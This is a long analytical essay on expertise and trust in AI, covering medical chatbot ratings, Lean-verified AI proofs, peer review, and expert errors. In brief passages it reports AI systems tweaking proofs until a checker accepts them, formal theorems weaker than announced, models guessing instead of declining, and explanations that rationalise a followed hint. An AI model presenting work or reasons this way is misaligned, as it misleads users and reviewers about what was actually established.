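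Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the same models' replies to 30 questions posted on a medical forum. None of the raters knew which model had written which reply. The physicians gave the models clearly different ratings, with ChatGPT ahead on accuracy, completeness and urgency. The laypeople rated all three models favourably and hardly distinguished between them. They tended to find ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when physicians rated those replies as more accurate and complete.

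*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) suggests this is because a novice may go by a reply's tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it gets the urgency right and is only as confident as the evidence allows. The evidence from Afolabi and colleagues is thin, however. They had only fifteen raters, and most of the laypeople were in their twenties. Physicians also scored medical qualities, while laypeople scored how clear, usable and trustworthy a reply seemed, and three models can be equally clear without being equally accurate. Newer models have since replaced all three.

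It would help if models declined questions they couldn't answer correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. The first figure below comes from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

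| Model | Share of such questions on which it guessed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

A model that rarely guesses may still answer fewer questions correctly than one that guesses often. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another gets only 50 right and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. The first gives about 12 wrong answers and is right 87% of the time when it answers. The second gives 2 wrong answers and is right 96% of the time when it answers, but it leaves 48 questions unanswered. Someone who can check answers may prefer the first model. A patient who can't check them has good reason to prefer the second, but she can't tell from a single fluent reply which kind she is using.

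Experience can teach people when to rely on a system. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), players of a question-answering game got better over seven rounds at judging when to trust an AI partner, and skilled players were better at it than unskilled ones. But patients, unlike quiz players, often don't find out what the right answer was.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Someone who has found a source more reliable than themselves still has to decide what to do with their own opinion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has defended the view that a human authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, prefers to treat an authority's verdict as one strong reason to weigh among the others.

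The argument for replacement is simple. If an AI system is right about some yes-or-no question 90% of the time and a user is right 70% of the time, she does best by always adopting its answer. Meehl made the same case against overruling a formula on a hunch.

If she weighed her own judgment and the system's perfectly, she would reach the same answer, but with a different degree of confidence. If her errors are independent of the system's, the system is right 95% of the time when they agree and 79% of the time when they disagree. She should side with it in both cases, but when they disagree she might want another opinion before an operation. If two independent doctors, each right 80% of the time, both contradict the system, they have a 64% chance of being right. Someone who had replaced every other reason with the AI's verdict would still follow the system.

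Replacement also goes wrong in cases like Meehl's broken leg. A patient who remembers that penicillin once made her face swell shouldn't ignore that just because a reliable system recommends penicillin. Lange thinks the danger is greater with AI than with human experts, because users can't easily see what the system took into account and may assume it already takes account of everything they know.

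People are bad at weighing advice against their own judgment. They overrate their own hunches, and they can count the same fact twice. If a woman tells a chatbot about her cough and it concludes that she has a virus, the cough shouldn't make her more confident in that conclusion, which already takes it into account.

Lange's own rule limits this danger. Under it, a user should defer by default but hold back if the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, if there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or if she has information that the system probably didn't use. In ordinary cases, the rule works much like replacement. The exceptions are sensible, but a novice may not know where a system's proven area ends or which rival is comparably reliable, so she faces Goldman's original problem again when she applies them.

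Novices seem to defer to advice more than experts do. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), the 152 participants who described themselves as beginner or intermediate investors moved further towards an AI's advice than the 88 who called themselves advanced or expert. That may be reasonable, since beginners have weaker grounds for their own judgments, but it becomes a problem if they follow bad advice as readily as good advice.

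The patient with the penicillin reaction can also tell her adviser about it and ask again. A doctor will choose another drug or explain why the first one is safe. A chatbot may do the same, but if it would change its answer after any objection, the change is no evidence that the new answer is better. She can test this by raising an objection she knows is baseless.

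## What do experts add when a machine can produce and check the answer?

A patient who tests a chatbot with a baseless objection learns only whether it backs down. Mathematicians have a much better test, because a computer can check every step of a proof. AI systems now also find many of the proofs. Mathematics is therefore a good place to look for what experts contribute besides correct answers.

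### What Lean certifies

Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from definitions, earlier theorems or a few basic assumptions, called axioms. According to Lean's textbook, most systems of this kind produce a complete record of the proof, which a separate program can recheck.

Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* explains that proof-checking programs have existed for decades, but a person first had to translate the proof into code. AI now does most of the translation. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents at Anthropic spent eleven days producing a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. People commented on priorities and offered encouragement, but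 the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

That one line is easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version that looks right but lets a, b and c be zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

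A slip that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone claims that some whole number greater than 1 is both a square and a cube, but leaves "greater than 1" out of the Lean statement. A proof can then use 1, which equals both 1² and 1³. Lean will correctly accept the proof, even though it doesn't establish the original claim. A proof that used 64, which is 8² and 4³, would establish both versions.

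In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena estimates that around 38 of the 290 have code that doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Although OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, a reader who saw Lean code attached to the paper could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

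The kernel can also have bugs, and developers fixed one in 2026. Lean's Comparator tool tests whether a proof uses only permitted axioms and establishes exactly the statement that someone has already approved. It can also run a second kernel, so a false proof would have to get past two separately written programs.

When Lean accepts a proof, it hasn't checked the prose that comes with it. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time if a suitable force acts on the fluid. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the Lean version at about 230,000 lines. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean version doesn't match OpenAI's written proof. An AI system can change the argument until Lean accepts it, and the written argument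 may still contain a mistake.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer could resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical prose. The proof concerns the hardest possible texts, while experts usually need to settle only what one particular statement means. It also gives no reason to think that people could resolve every ambiguity.

Lean can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving. Buzzard has a five-year grant to put Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he thinks Anthropic's result reveals nothing about mathematics. Mathematicians had accepted Andrew Wiles's proof since the 1990s, but the result showed them how much AI could now translate into Lean.

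### The Yang–Mills committee

4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) recounts how the physicists Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a new type of theory in 1954. Physicists now use a quantum version to describe the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. It makes excellent predictions, but for decades nobody could show that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. OpenAI proved this in October 2026, settling half of a problem with a million-dollar prize.

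OpenAI recruited outside experts for this result and for two others, including its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in computer science. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), their job was to understand, verify and explain the proofs, check which earlier work the proofs used, and decide how to release them. David Gross, who shared a Nobel prize for work on the strong force, chaired the five-person Yang–Mills group. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had written the official description of the prize problem with Edward Witten, so he had already helped define what a solution must do.

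Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." In early November they were comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found that OpenAI's formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory. It had the same kind of gap as the statement about squares and cubes. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

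The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on. Lean can't detect this, because a proof is equally valid whoever had the idea. Credit affects who gets jobs and grants, and it helps readers find the work they need to understand an idea.

Mathematicians complained that the committee kept the material to itself while it worked. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reported in early November that the committee hoped to release the Lean code within a week but would hold back 1,147 written pages for longer. The committee thought its discoveries justified a short delay, so that readers would get the proof together with an account of what it established. But its findings also support the critics, because more readers might have found the weak Yang–Mills theorem sooner.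 Bastounis and colleagues, whom OpenAI hadn't appointed, published their objections to the Navier–Stokes proof within weeks. On 25 November the committee released everything it still had, marked as unassessed, and said that physicists as a community should decide such policies.

### Errors in the experts' own proof

A computer can also show that experts were wrong. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into building blocks called simple groups. The classification theorem sorts all of these into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

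About 100 mathematicians proved the theorem in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Hardly anyone could check all of it, so each contributor relied on others, much as Hardwig's 99 physicists did. Remmert and Waldecker use the proof's history in *Big mathematics* to study the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics. The trust was sometimes premature. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one large case lacked a finished proof until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published one of about 1,200 pages in 2004.

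In October 2026 the start-up Axiom Math released a version of the classification of finite simple groups that Lean had checked from beginning to end. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the errors found in the published articles were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Another 34 differences from the published record needed more attention. The biggest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided the faulty argument by using a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

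The experts were therefore right about the theorem, though they were wrong about part of the reason. Their confidence rested partly on the way many results in group theory fitted together, which turned out to be good evidence. But there is no longer a good case for preferring a human referee to Lean when checking whether one line of a proof follows from another.

People still have to trust the definitions. Xena notes that about 5,600 lines of Axiom's code define the things the classification is about, and that Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence for the definitions is that the proof works. This is good evidence against a definition that describes the wrong group, because the right group would then be missing from the list and nobody could prove the list complete. It is weaker evidence against a definition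 that lets in too much, because a list with extra entries can still be complete.

### Doing the work and talking about it

Members of a committee like Gross's can judge a proof that none of them found. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans made a related distinction in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) between contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, and interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it competently with those who do it. People gain interactional expertise by spending a long time with those who work in the field. Collins had spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. He couldn't have built their detectors, but he could follow their arguments and join in.

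Collins, Evans and their colleagues tested the idea with an imitation game. A judge types questions to two hidden people, one who has some ability or experience and one who pretends to, and tries to work out which is which. In one version, colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision. In another, people without perfect pitch pretended to be able to name any note they heard.

The researchers expected the colour-blind people to do better because they had grown up surrounded by talk about colour, while few people spend much time around those with perfect pitch. As expected, judges usually spotted the people without perfect pitch but had great difficulty spotting those who were colour-blind.

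Collins also took a test himself, in which he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions about the field and nine researchers compared the answers. Seven of the researchers couldn't tell who was who, and two thought Collins was the physicist. With one sociologist and seven questions, the test is more a demonstration than a measurement. It shows that someone can talk like an expert without being able to do the expert's work, but not that a laboratory should take that person's advice on technical tasks such as hanging a mirror.

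A chatbot resembles an extreme case of interactional expertise, since it has learned from what people in almost every field have written. It also suggests a weakness in the imitation game, because a system trained on experts' answers may pass without having much other ability. But in mathematics, AI systems now do the work too. That work consists largely of producing arguments, which a computer can check repeatedly, whereas an experimental physicist also has to get equipment to work.

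Getting equipment to work takes a lot of tacit knowledge. In a 1974 study, Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded using published articles alone. Those that succeeded had all been in touch with someone who had already built one, though such contact didn't guarantee success. Some of the missing knowledge was simple, such as how short a certain wire had to be, but people hadn't realised that it mattered.

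A camera, a better manual or an AI system might capture the length of a wire. Other tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, is hard to describe even when its owner tries, but a machine may still be able to learn it. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It could learn this way because every game of Go has a clear result and a computer can play millions of games. Laboratory work gives slower and more expensive feedback. So experts are often the only source of tacit knowledge today, but the evidence doesn't show that they have to be.

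### Choosing the problem and defining success

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from about 4,000 problems that its model had attempted, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Somebody had to choose those problems, and mathematicians had posed the most famous ones. Machines can suggest problems too. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that produced conjectures about networks, and mathematicians published papers proving or refuting them. Axiom's project also led to a new result in group theory.

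Which problems deserve the effort depends on what people want. An AI system could learn to predict which theorems mathematicians will find interesting, but their interests would still set the standard. In medicine, patients rather than experts should often set the standard. A singer with repeated throat infections may care more about keeping her voice than about avoiding another week in bed. Her surgeon knows more than she does about how an operation might affect her voice, but not about how much singing matters to her.

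Once someone has decided what they want, an expert can turn it into a test that is hard to pass without achieving it. The Yang–Mills committee did this, and so do people who decide whether a new arrest should count as reoffending. Machines can already help. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had one AI agent compare parts of Anthropic's proof with the original papers and a second agent challenge the first one's report. The proof's intermediate results often differed from those in the papers, sometimes because they covered only the special case the proof needed. None of the differences he investigated was a mathematical error.

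One audit of one proof weakens the claim that only people can compare a formal statement with its intended meaning, but it can't show that people are unnecessary. There is still good reason to involve somebody independent, because a model that writes a proof and then checks whether the statement means what it should may misread the same definition twice.

### Noticing an unusual case

Experts are also supposed to recognise when the usual rules don't apply. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, base their account on Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's model of skill. Beginners work through a checklist but stop needing it with experience, like nurses who could sense infections in newborn babies without one. On this view, expert intuition includes sensing when a familiar situation has become unfamiliar and needs careful thought.

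Rousse and Scapini argue that experts will increasingly direct and assess the work of AI systems, using judgement that "no algorithm can automate." They support this with examples from practice and a portrait of an accountant, Maya, rather than a comparison of people and machines. Scapini works for an AI company, Anchorsite AI, and some of the examples come from consulting. Psychologists also disagree about what intuition is. Fernand Gobet, a critic of the Dreyfus model, thinks it depends on recognising stored patterns and searching ahead from them. If he is right, it is hard to see why a machine couldn't do the same.

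The evidence so far is mixed. AI note writers on X corrected a meme because they missed the joke, a mistake volunteers were less likely to make. But the tool that checked clinicians' notes in Nairobi caught mistakes that the clinicians would otherwise have made, and Meehl's studies suggest that experts see exceptions far too often. People still seem better than machines at noticing that a question rests on a misunderstanding, but nobody has shown that this advantage will last.

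### Recording an expert's judgement

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Robbie Goldfarb and four colleagues call expert judgement irreplaceable. They propose to record it so that AI systems can apply it thousands of times.

Senior experts are first shown some AI answers and interviewed about what they noticed, what they compared each answer with and what would have changed their mind. A small group turns the interviews into written standards. Other experts use the standards to label a set of answers, and a senior expert settles disagreements. Finally, engineers adjust an AI judge until its labels match the experts' about as well as possible. The standards stay fixed while they do this, so nobody can improve the match by changing what counts as a good answer.

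The team tried this on AI answers about the news. Pairs of experts agreed with each other at 0.83 and 0.69 on two measures of source quality and at 0.72 on political neutrality, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge's scores against the experts' consensus aren't comparable to these, because they are F1 scores, which combine the share of the judge's positive labels that were right with the share of the experts' positive labels it found. The judge scored 0.81 and 0.97 on the two measures of source quality and 0.86 on political neutrality.

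These are good results for a task that depends on judgement, and they fit Dawes's results for models of judges. The team also reports that ordinary AI models did much worse without the standards. That is less impressive, since a model that has never seen the standards will lose marks for using different ones, even sensible ones.

All five authors are affiliated with Forum AI, which developed the method. They argue that AI developers can't credibly assess their own products and that outside assessors need experts. Both points are reasonable, but Forum AI sells such assessments and would benefit if people accepted these arguments. The same caution applies to its assessment of its own method.

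If the method works, an organisation needs only a few experts to set the standards for millions of decisions. It will need them again when the world changes, for example if a reliable news site gets a new owner. The method can't record what experts would say about a situation that none of them has thought of yet. An AI system might still handle that situation well, but its agreement with old labels wouldn't be evidence of that.

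### Explaining and passing on knowledge

In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the release as about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note. Mathematicians can use the theorem at once, but nobody can learn much by reading that many lines, so they will need a shorter account to find out why it is true and whether the idea works elsewhere. The mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that his profession's real product is human understanding, and that proofs are one way of achieving it.

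So far, people often write the explanations of machines' answers. *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (Axios, May 2026) reported that five journals had accepted proofs from Axiom's system, with articles written by humans. AI systems also write explanations, and will answer a tenth follow-up question as readily as the first. But an explanation may have little to do with how the system reached its answer. Afolabi and colleagues found that models followed a hint and then gave medical reasons for their answers. This matters less in mathematics, because a student can test an explanation by trying to prove something new with it.

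Experts also train their successors. In 2015 Scientific American reported on a 350-page guide to the classification of finite simple groups, in which four mathematicians who knew it well tried to pass on an overview that was scattered through thousands of pages. Axiom's code doesn't make that overview any easier to acquire. But people can learn from machines, as professional Go players have learned new moves from AI programs that can't explain them in words. The bigger uncertainty is whether enough people will still want to learn.

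### Is a reliable AI an expert?

Philosophers disagree about whether a very accurate AI system is an expert. Lange counts some systems as authorities because they have proved more reliable than people. If someone should defer to a doctor who is right 90% of the time, it would be odd to ignore a system that is right 95% of the time on the same questions just because it isn't a person. Lange's rule for deferring to AI does allow several exceptions.

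*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems aren't experts, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities, such as those of a careful and open-minded inquirer, and AI systems have neither. It also argues that predictive accuracy alone doesn't oblige anyone to defer to them. However, it argues that a person who properly uses an AI system can form a hybrid with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority.

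Whether a machine understands its answers depends on what understanding means. If it means being able to use an idea in new cases, connect it with others and give reasons, researchers can test for it. By that standard, it is hard to deny that a system that proves long-standing conjectures understands some mathematics. Grundmann's requirement that an expert should reason well from a field's evidence supports the same conclusion, since the evidence in mathematics is proof. A throat score fails the test completely. Chatbots have sometimes failed it in medicine, as when they gave conflicting advice about a brain haemorrhage in Bean and colleagues' trial. If understanding requires conscious experience, none of these tests can show whether a machine has it.

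Doctors using AI have sometimes done worse than the AI alone, and members of the public have done far worse than it did. The argument in *Experts or Authorities?* applies only to people who use a system successfully, so it doesn't imply that adding a person always helps. The label matters less to a patient than the system's track record, but she needs more than that record if she wants to know why the advice fits her or what to do when her case changes.

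### Answering for mistakes

Three of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had to be withdrawn because of a sign error. OpenAI had listed only itself as author. When a mathematician publishes a false theorem, colleagues know whom to ask, and the mathematician's reputation suffers. A company can also correct the record and lose credibility, but no individual there has the same reason to read each paper carefully before it is released.

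Courts have so far held people and organisations responsible for what their AI systems produce. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted invented cases that came from ChatGPT. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars in compensation to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

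The lawyers were experts, but Air Canada didn't need expertise to pay. Compensation requires someone with money and a legal duty, such as a company or an insurer. Removing a licence requires someone who has one. Rousse and Scapini argue that a human practitioner must vouch for AI work and answer for its failures. That describes present law and professional practice fairly well and may be a good rule, but it doesn't follow from any limit on what machines can do. Legislators could instead make developers pay for every serious error, whoever was using the system.

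Putting an expert's name on a decision can also hide who controls it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for something they had little control over a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If a clinic gives a doctor 300 AI-generated prescriptions to approve in an hour, she has 12 seconds for each, too little time to read most patients' histories. She can lose her licence over a mistake she had no realistic chance of catching, while the manager who set the pace keeps his job.

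## What does relying on trusted experts cost?

Experts can make serious mistakes even when they have enough time to do the job properly. They also decide which research appears at leading conferences, which newcomers get a hearing and what official bodies tell the public. Outsiders rarely see the good paper that reviewers rejected or the approach that nobody dared to try, so these losses are harder to notice than a wrong diagnosis.

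### Two committees, the same papers

The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, have twice tested whether separate committees would choose the same papers. Each time, they picked about 10% of submissions at random and gave each one to two committees that worked independently. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, analyse it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the 2021 repeat in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

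| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Share with different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |

The committees agreed on most papers because they both rejected most papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected 50.6%. If they had chosen at random, that figure would have been about 77%. The reviewers did much better than chance, but an accepted paper had only about an even chance of being accepted again.

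Some of this disagreement is harmless. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked committee members about the split decisions, the members said in 48% of their answers that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. But the committees also disagreed about the best papers. They picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, with only 3 in common, when random picks would have produced about one. The experiment also had flaws. Some authors replied properly only to the friendlier committee, which probably increased disagreement, while counting the 118 withdrawn papers as agreement reduced it.

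Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly without being right, for example if both accepted the papers with the most references. When reviewers make mistakes, some variety among them at least gives an unusual paper a chance elsewhere. Seven years later, they compared the 2014 scores with each paper's citation count. Among accepted papers there was no clear relationship (a correlation of 0.05), and among rejected papers there was a weak one (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. However, citations are a rough measure of quality, and a correlation tends to shrink when all the papers have fairly high scores.

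The problem may be getting worse. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) used reviewers' first ratings to model another AI conference, ICLR. They estimate that a second set of reviewers would choose 47% of the same papers for the 2027 conference, down from 56% for 2023. Up to 2025, reviewers disagreed about as much as before, but fewer papers stood out. The 2027 conference had fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale. If each review takes three hours, the first round alone took about 188 years of working time.

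### After a star scientist dies

Reviewers may also judge a paper by who wrote it. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts how the psychologists Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve articles to the journals that had already published them, after replacing the authors' prestigious institutions with invented ones. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. The journals sent nine articles through review and rejected eight. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because leading journals reject most submissions and Peters and Ceci had no comparison group that kept the original institutions. A controlled experiment at a 2017 computing conference provides better evidence. Reviewers who could see the authors' identities favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions more than reviewers who couldn't.

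Newcomers may also stay away without anyone rejecting them. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died while still doing research, at a median age of 61.

They took papers from each star's last five years and used software to find other articles on the same subject. Each set of articles counted as a small subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. They compared these with 31,142 subfields built around similar papers by stars who were still alive, because research on most subjects eventually slows down. If outsiders' papers fell from 100 to 80 a year in subfields with a living star and from 100 to 87 in those that had lost one, a star's death would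 have raised outsiders' output by about 9% relative to the comparison group.

| Papers in the dead star's subfield | Change relative to living stars' subfields |
|---|---|
| By the star's former co-authors | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, counting only the most-cited 1% of papers | +38% |

Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield, rather than from the star's old rivals. They worked on its main questions but brought in newer ideas from elsewhere. The stars had seldom kept them out directly, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on government funding panels and three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders didn't want to challenge such a dominant figure. Outsiders' papers rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars and about 4% after the deaths of the others, which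 supports this explanation.

These figures don't show that science would be better off without its stars. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so their new papers replaced work on other subjects. A dominant scientist may help a young field agree on its methods, and the hope of becoming one may encourage people to take risks. The results also fit Planck's remark less well than the title suggests, because most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, while the deaths of elderly stars made little difference.

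### Covid-19 in the air

A good paper rejected by one conference can be accepted by the next if the reviewers make different mistakes, but resubmitting is less likely to help when a whole profession has learned the same error from the same textbooks.

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that the Covid-19 virus was not airborne, except during certain medical procedures, and called claims to the contrary misinformation. It said the virus spread through large droplets, which soon fall to the ground, and through contaminated surfaces. If that were right, keeping a distance and cleaning surfaces would prevent most infections. But the virus also spreads in tiny particles that can float for hours and build up in a closed room, so people also need ventilation and well-fitting masks, even when they sit far apart.

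Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, describe how slowly health agencies accepted that COVID-19 spreads through the air. WHO began to promote ventilation in November 2020, accepted in April 2021 that floating particles were important, and clearly described the virus as airborne on a web page in December 2021. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a similar statement in September 2020, withdrew it three days later, and accepted airborne spread in May 2021.

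Jimenez and colleagues trace the mistake to 1910, when the American health official Charles Chapin helped persuade his profession that diseases hardly ever spread through the air. He was arguing against an old theory that blamed bad air for almost all disease. Later experts saw that people mostly caught respiratory infections at close range and took this as evidence that droplets spread them. But floating particles are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so the same observation fits both explanations.

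Several of these authors had argued in 2020 that the virus was airborne, so they are judging their own opponents. However, the independent UK Covid-19 Inquiry reached a similar conclusion about British hospitals. Its *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* called the initial guidance on infection "flawed" and recommended that future guidance assume a virus can spread by any plausible route until evidence rules that route out.

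In WHO's defence, scientists had known about the virus for only about three months, and good masks were so scarce that a rush to buy them could have left hospitals short. Those are reasons to tell the public that the evidence was unsettled, but they don't justify calling the other view misinformation. Much of the pressure to correct the mistake came from other experts, in fields such as aerosol science and building engineering, so someone who had stopped listening to all experts would have missed their warnings.

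### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer scientists also relied for about 25 years on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which turned out to be false. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle that asks whether any choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With n variables, trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had found faster methods, but their running times still grew exponentially. Under the hypothesis, this was unavoidable because every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest puzzles, for some constant c above zero.

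OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, gives the running time of its method as roughly exp(n/√log n). For any constant c > 0, n/√log n is less than cn once n is large enough. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which one of the company's Claude models discovered.

Many published theorems say that if the hypothesis is true, then no fast method exists for some other problem. Those theorems are still correct, but they no longer give a reason to believe the other problem is hard. Szeider notes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that this affects every result that depends on the hypothesis or its stronger version. Researchers can find those results easily because their authors named the assumption.

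This case differs from the droplet theory because computer scientists called their claim a hypothesis and knew the risk of building on it. Hospital managers who read the 2020 guidance saw the theory stated as fact, with no indication of which rules would have to change if it was wrong. Anyone who believed the computer scientists' hypothesis still had little reason to look for a method it ruled out, but the practical loss seems small so far. Szeider calculates that OpenAI's method just tries every possibility unless the puzzle is far too big for any computer to store.

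Mathematical work can contain hidden assumptions as well. In 2025 a journal published a supposed proof that P is not equal to NP, which would have settled the famous question of whether every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, objected that the proof made an unwarranted assumption about all possible methods. The journal's reviewers had approved the article, and other experts publicly pointed out the mistake.

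### Interests and limits

Experts may also have a stake in the answer, as in Goldman's example of company-funded cancer drug studies. Ignoring everyone with a stake would be a mistake, though, because the people who know most about a new drug often work for the company that developed it. It is usually better to make them disclose their stake and have someone independent repeat the work.

Other experts speak with authority on subjects they don't know well. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, gives the example of a climate scientist who is right that people are warming the planet but supports a policy that wouldn't work. It can be hard to see where an expert's field ends. In 2021 British vaccine advisers declined to recommend Covid-19 vaccination for children aged 12 to 15 because they were unsure about its safety. The government authorised it days later, citing wider concerns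 such as missed schooling. Both decisions could have been reasonable, because the advisers were answering a medical question and the government a broader one. In political forecasting, leaving one's own field seems to do little harm, since Tetlock's specialists were no more accurate within their fields than outside them.

### When an outsider disagrees

People who know about such failures may be tempted to trust their own judgement more. Two writers gave nearly opposite advice in 2017 on whether to do so.

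Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, argued in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* that outsiders should ask whether anyone would be rewarded for fixing an error. An amateur shouldn't expect to find an obviously underpriced share, because professionals would already have bought it and pushed the price up. Elsewhere, errors can last for three main reasons. The people in charge may not suffer from them, the people who know better may be unable to prove it, or everyone may be stuck with a practice that would hurt anyone who abandoned it alone.

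Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan was harming the economy by creating too little money, and that its governors had little to gain personally from correcting this. The bank changed its policy in 2013, and he took the stronger growth that followed as support for his view. When ordinary light boxes failed to treat his partner's winter depression, he found no study that had tested much brighter light. He filled his home with very bright lights anyway, and they seemed to help.

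Yudkowsky's question would have been useful in 2020, because health officials risked embarrassment if they changed their minds and earned no bonus for preventing infections. But it would also have encouraged people who thought that ivermectin, a cheap drug for parasites, cured Covid-19. No company stood to make much money by testing an old drug, so doctors could have been overlooking a cure. Large trials then found no meaningful benefit, which shows that poor incentives aren't enough to prove experts wrong, even though they can explain why an error persists.

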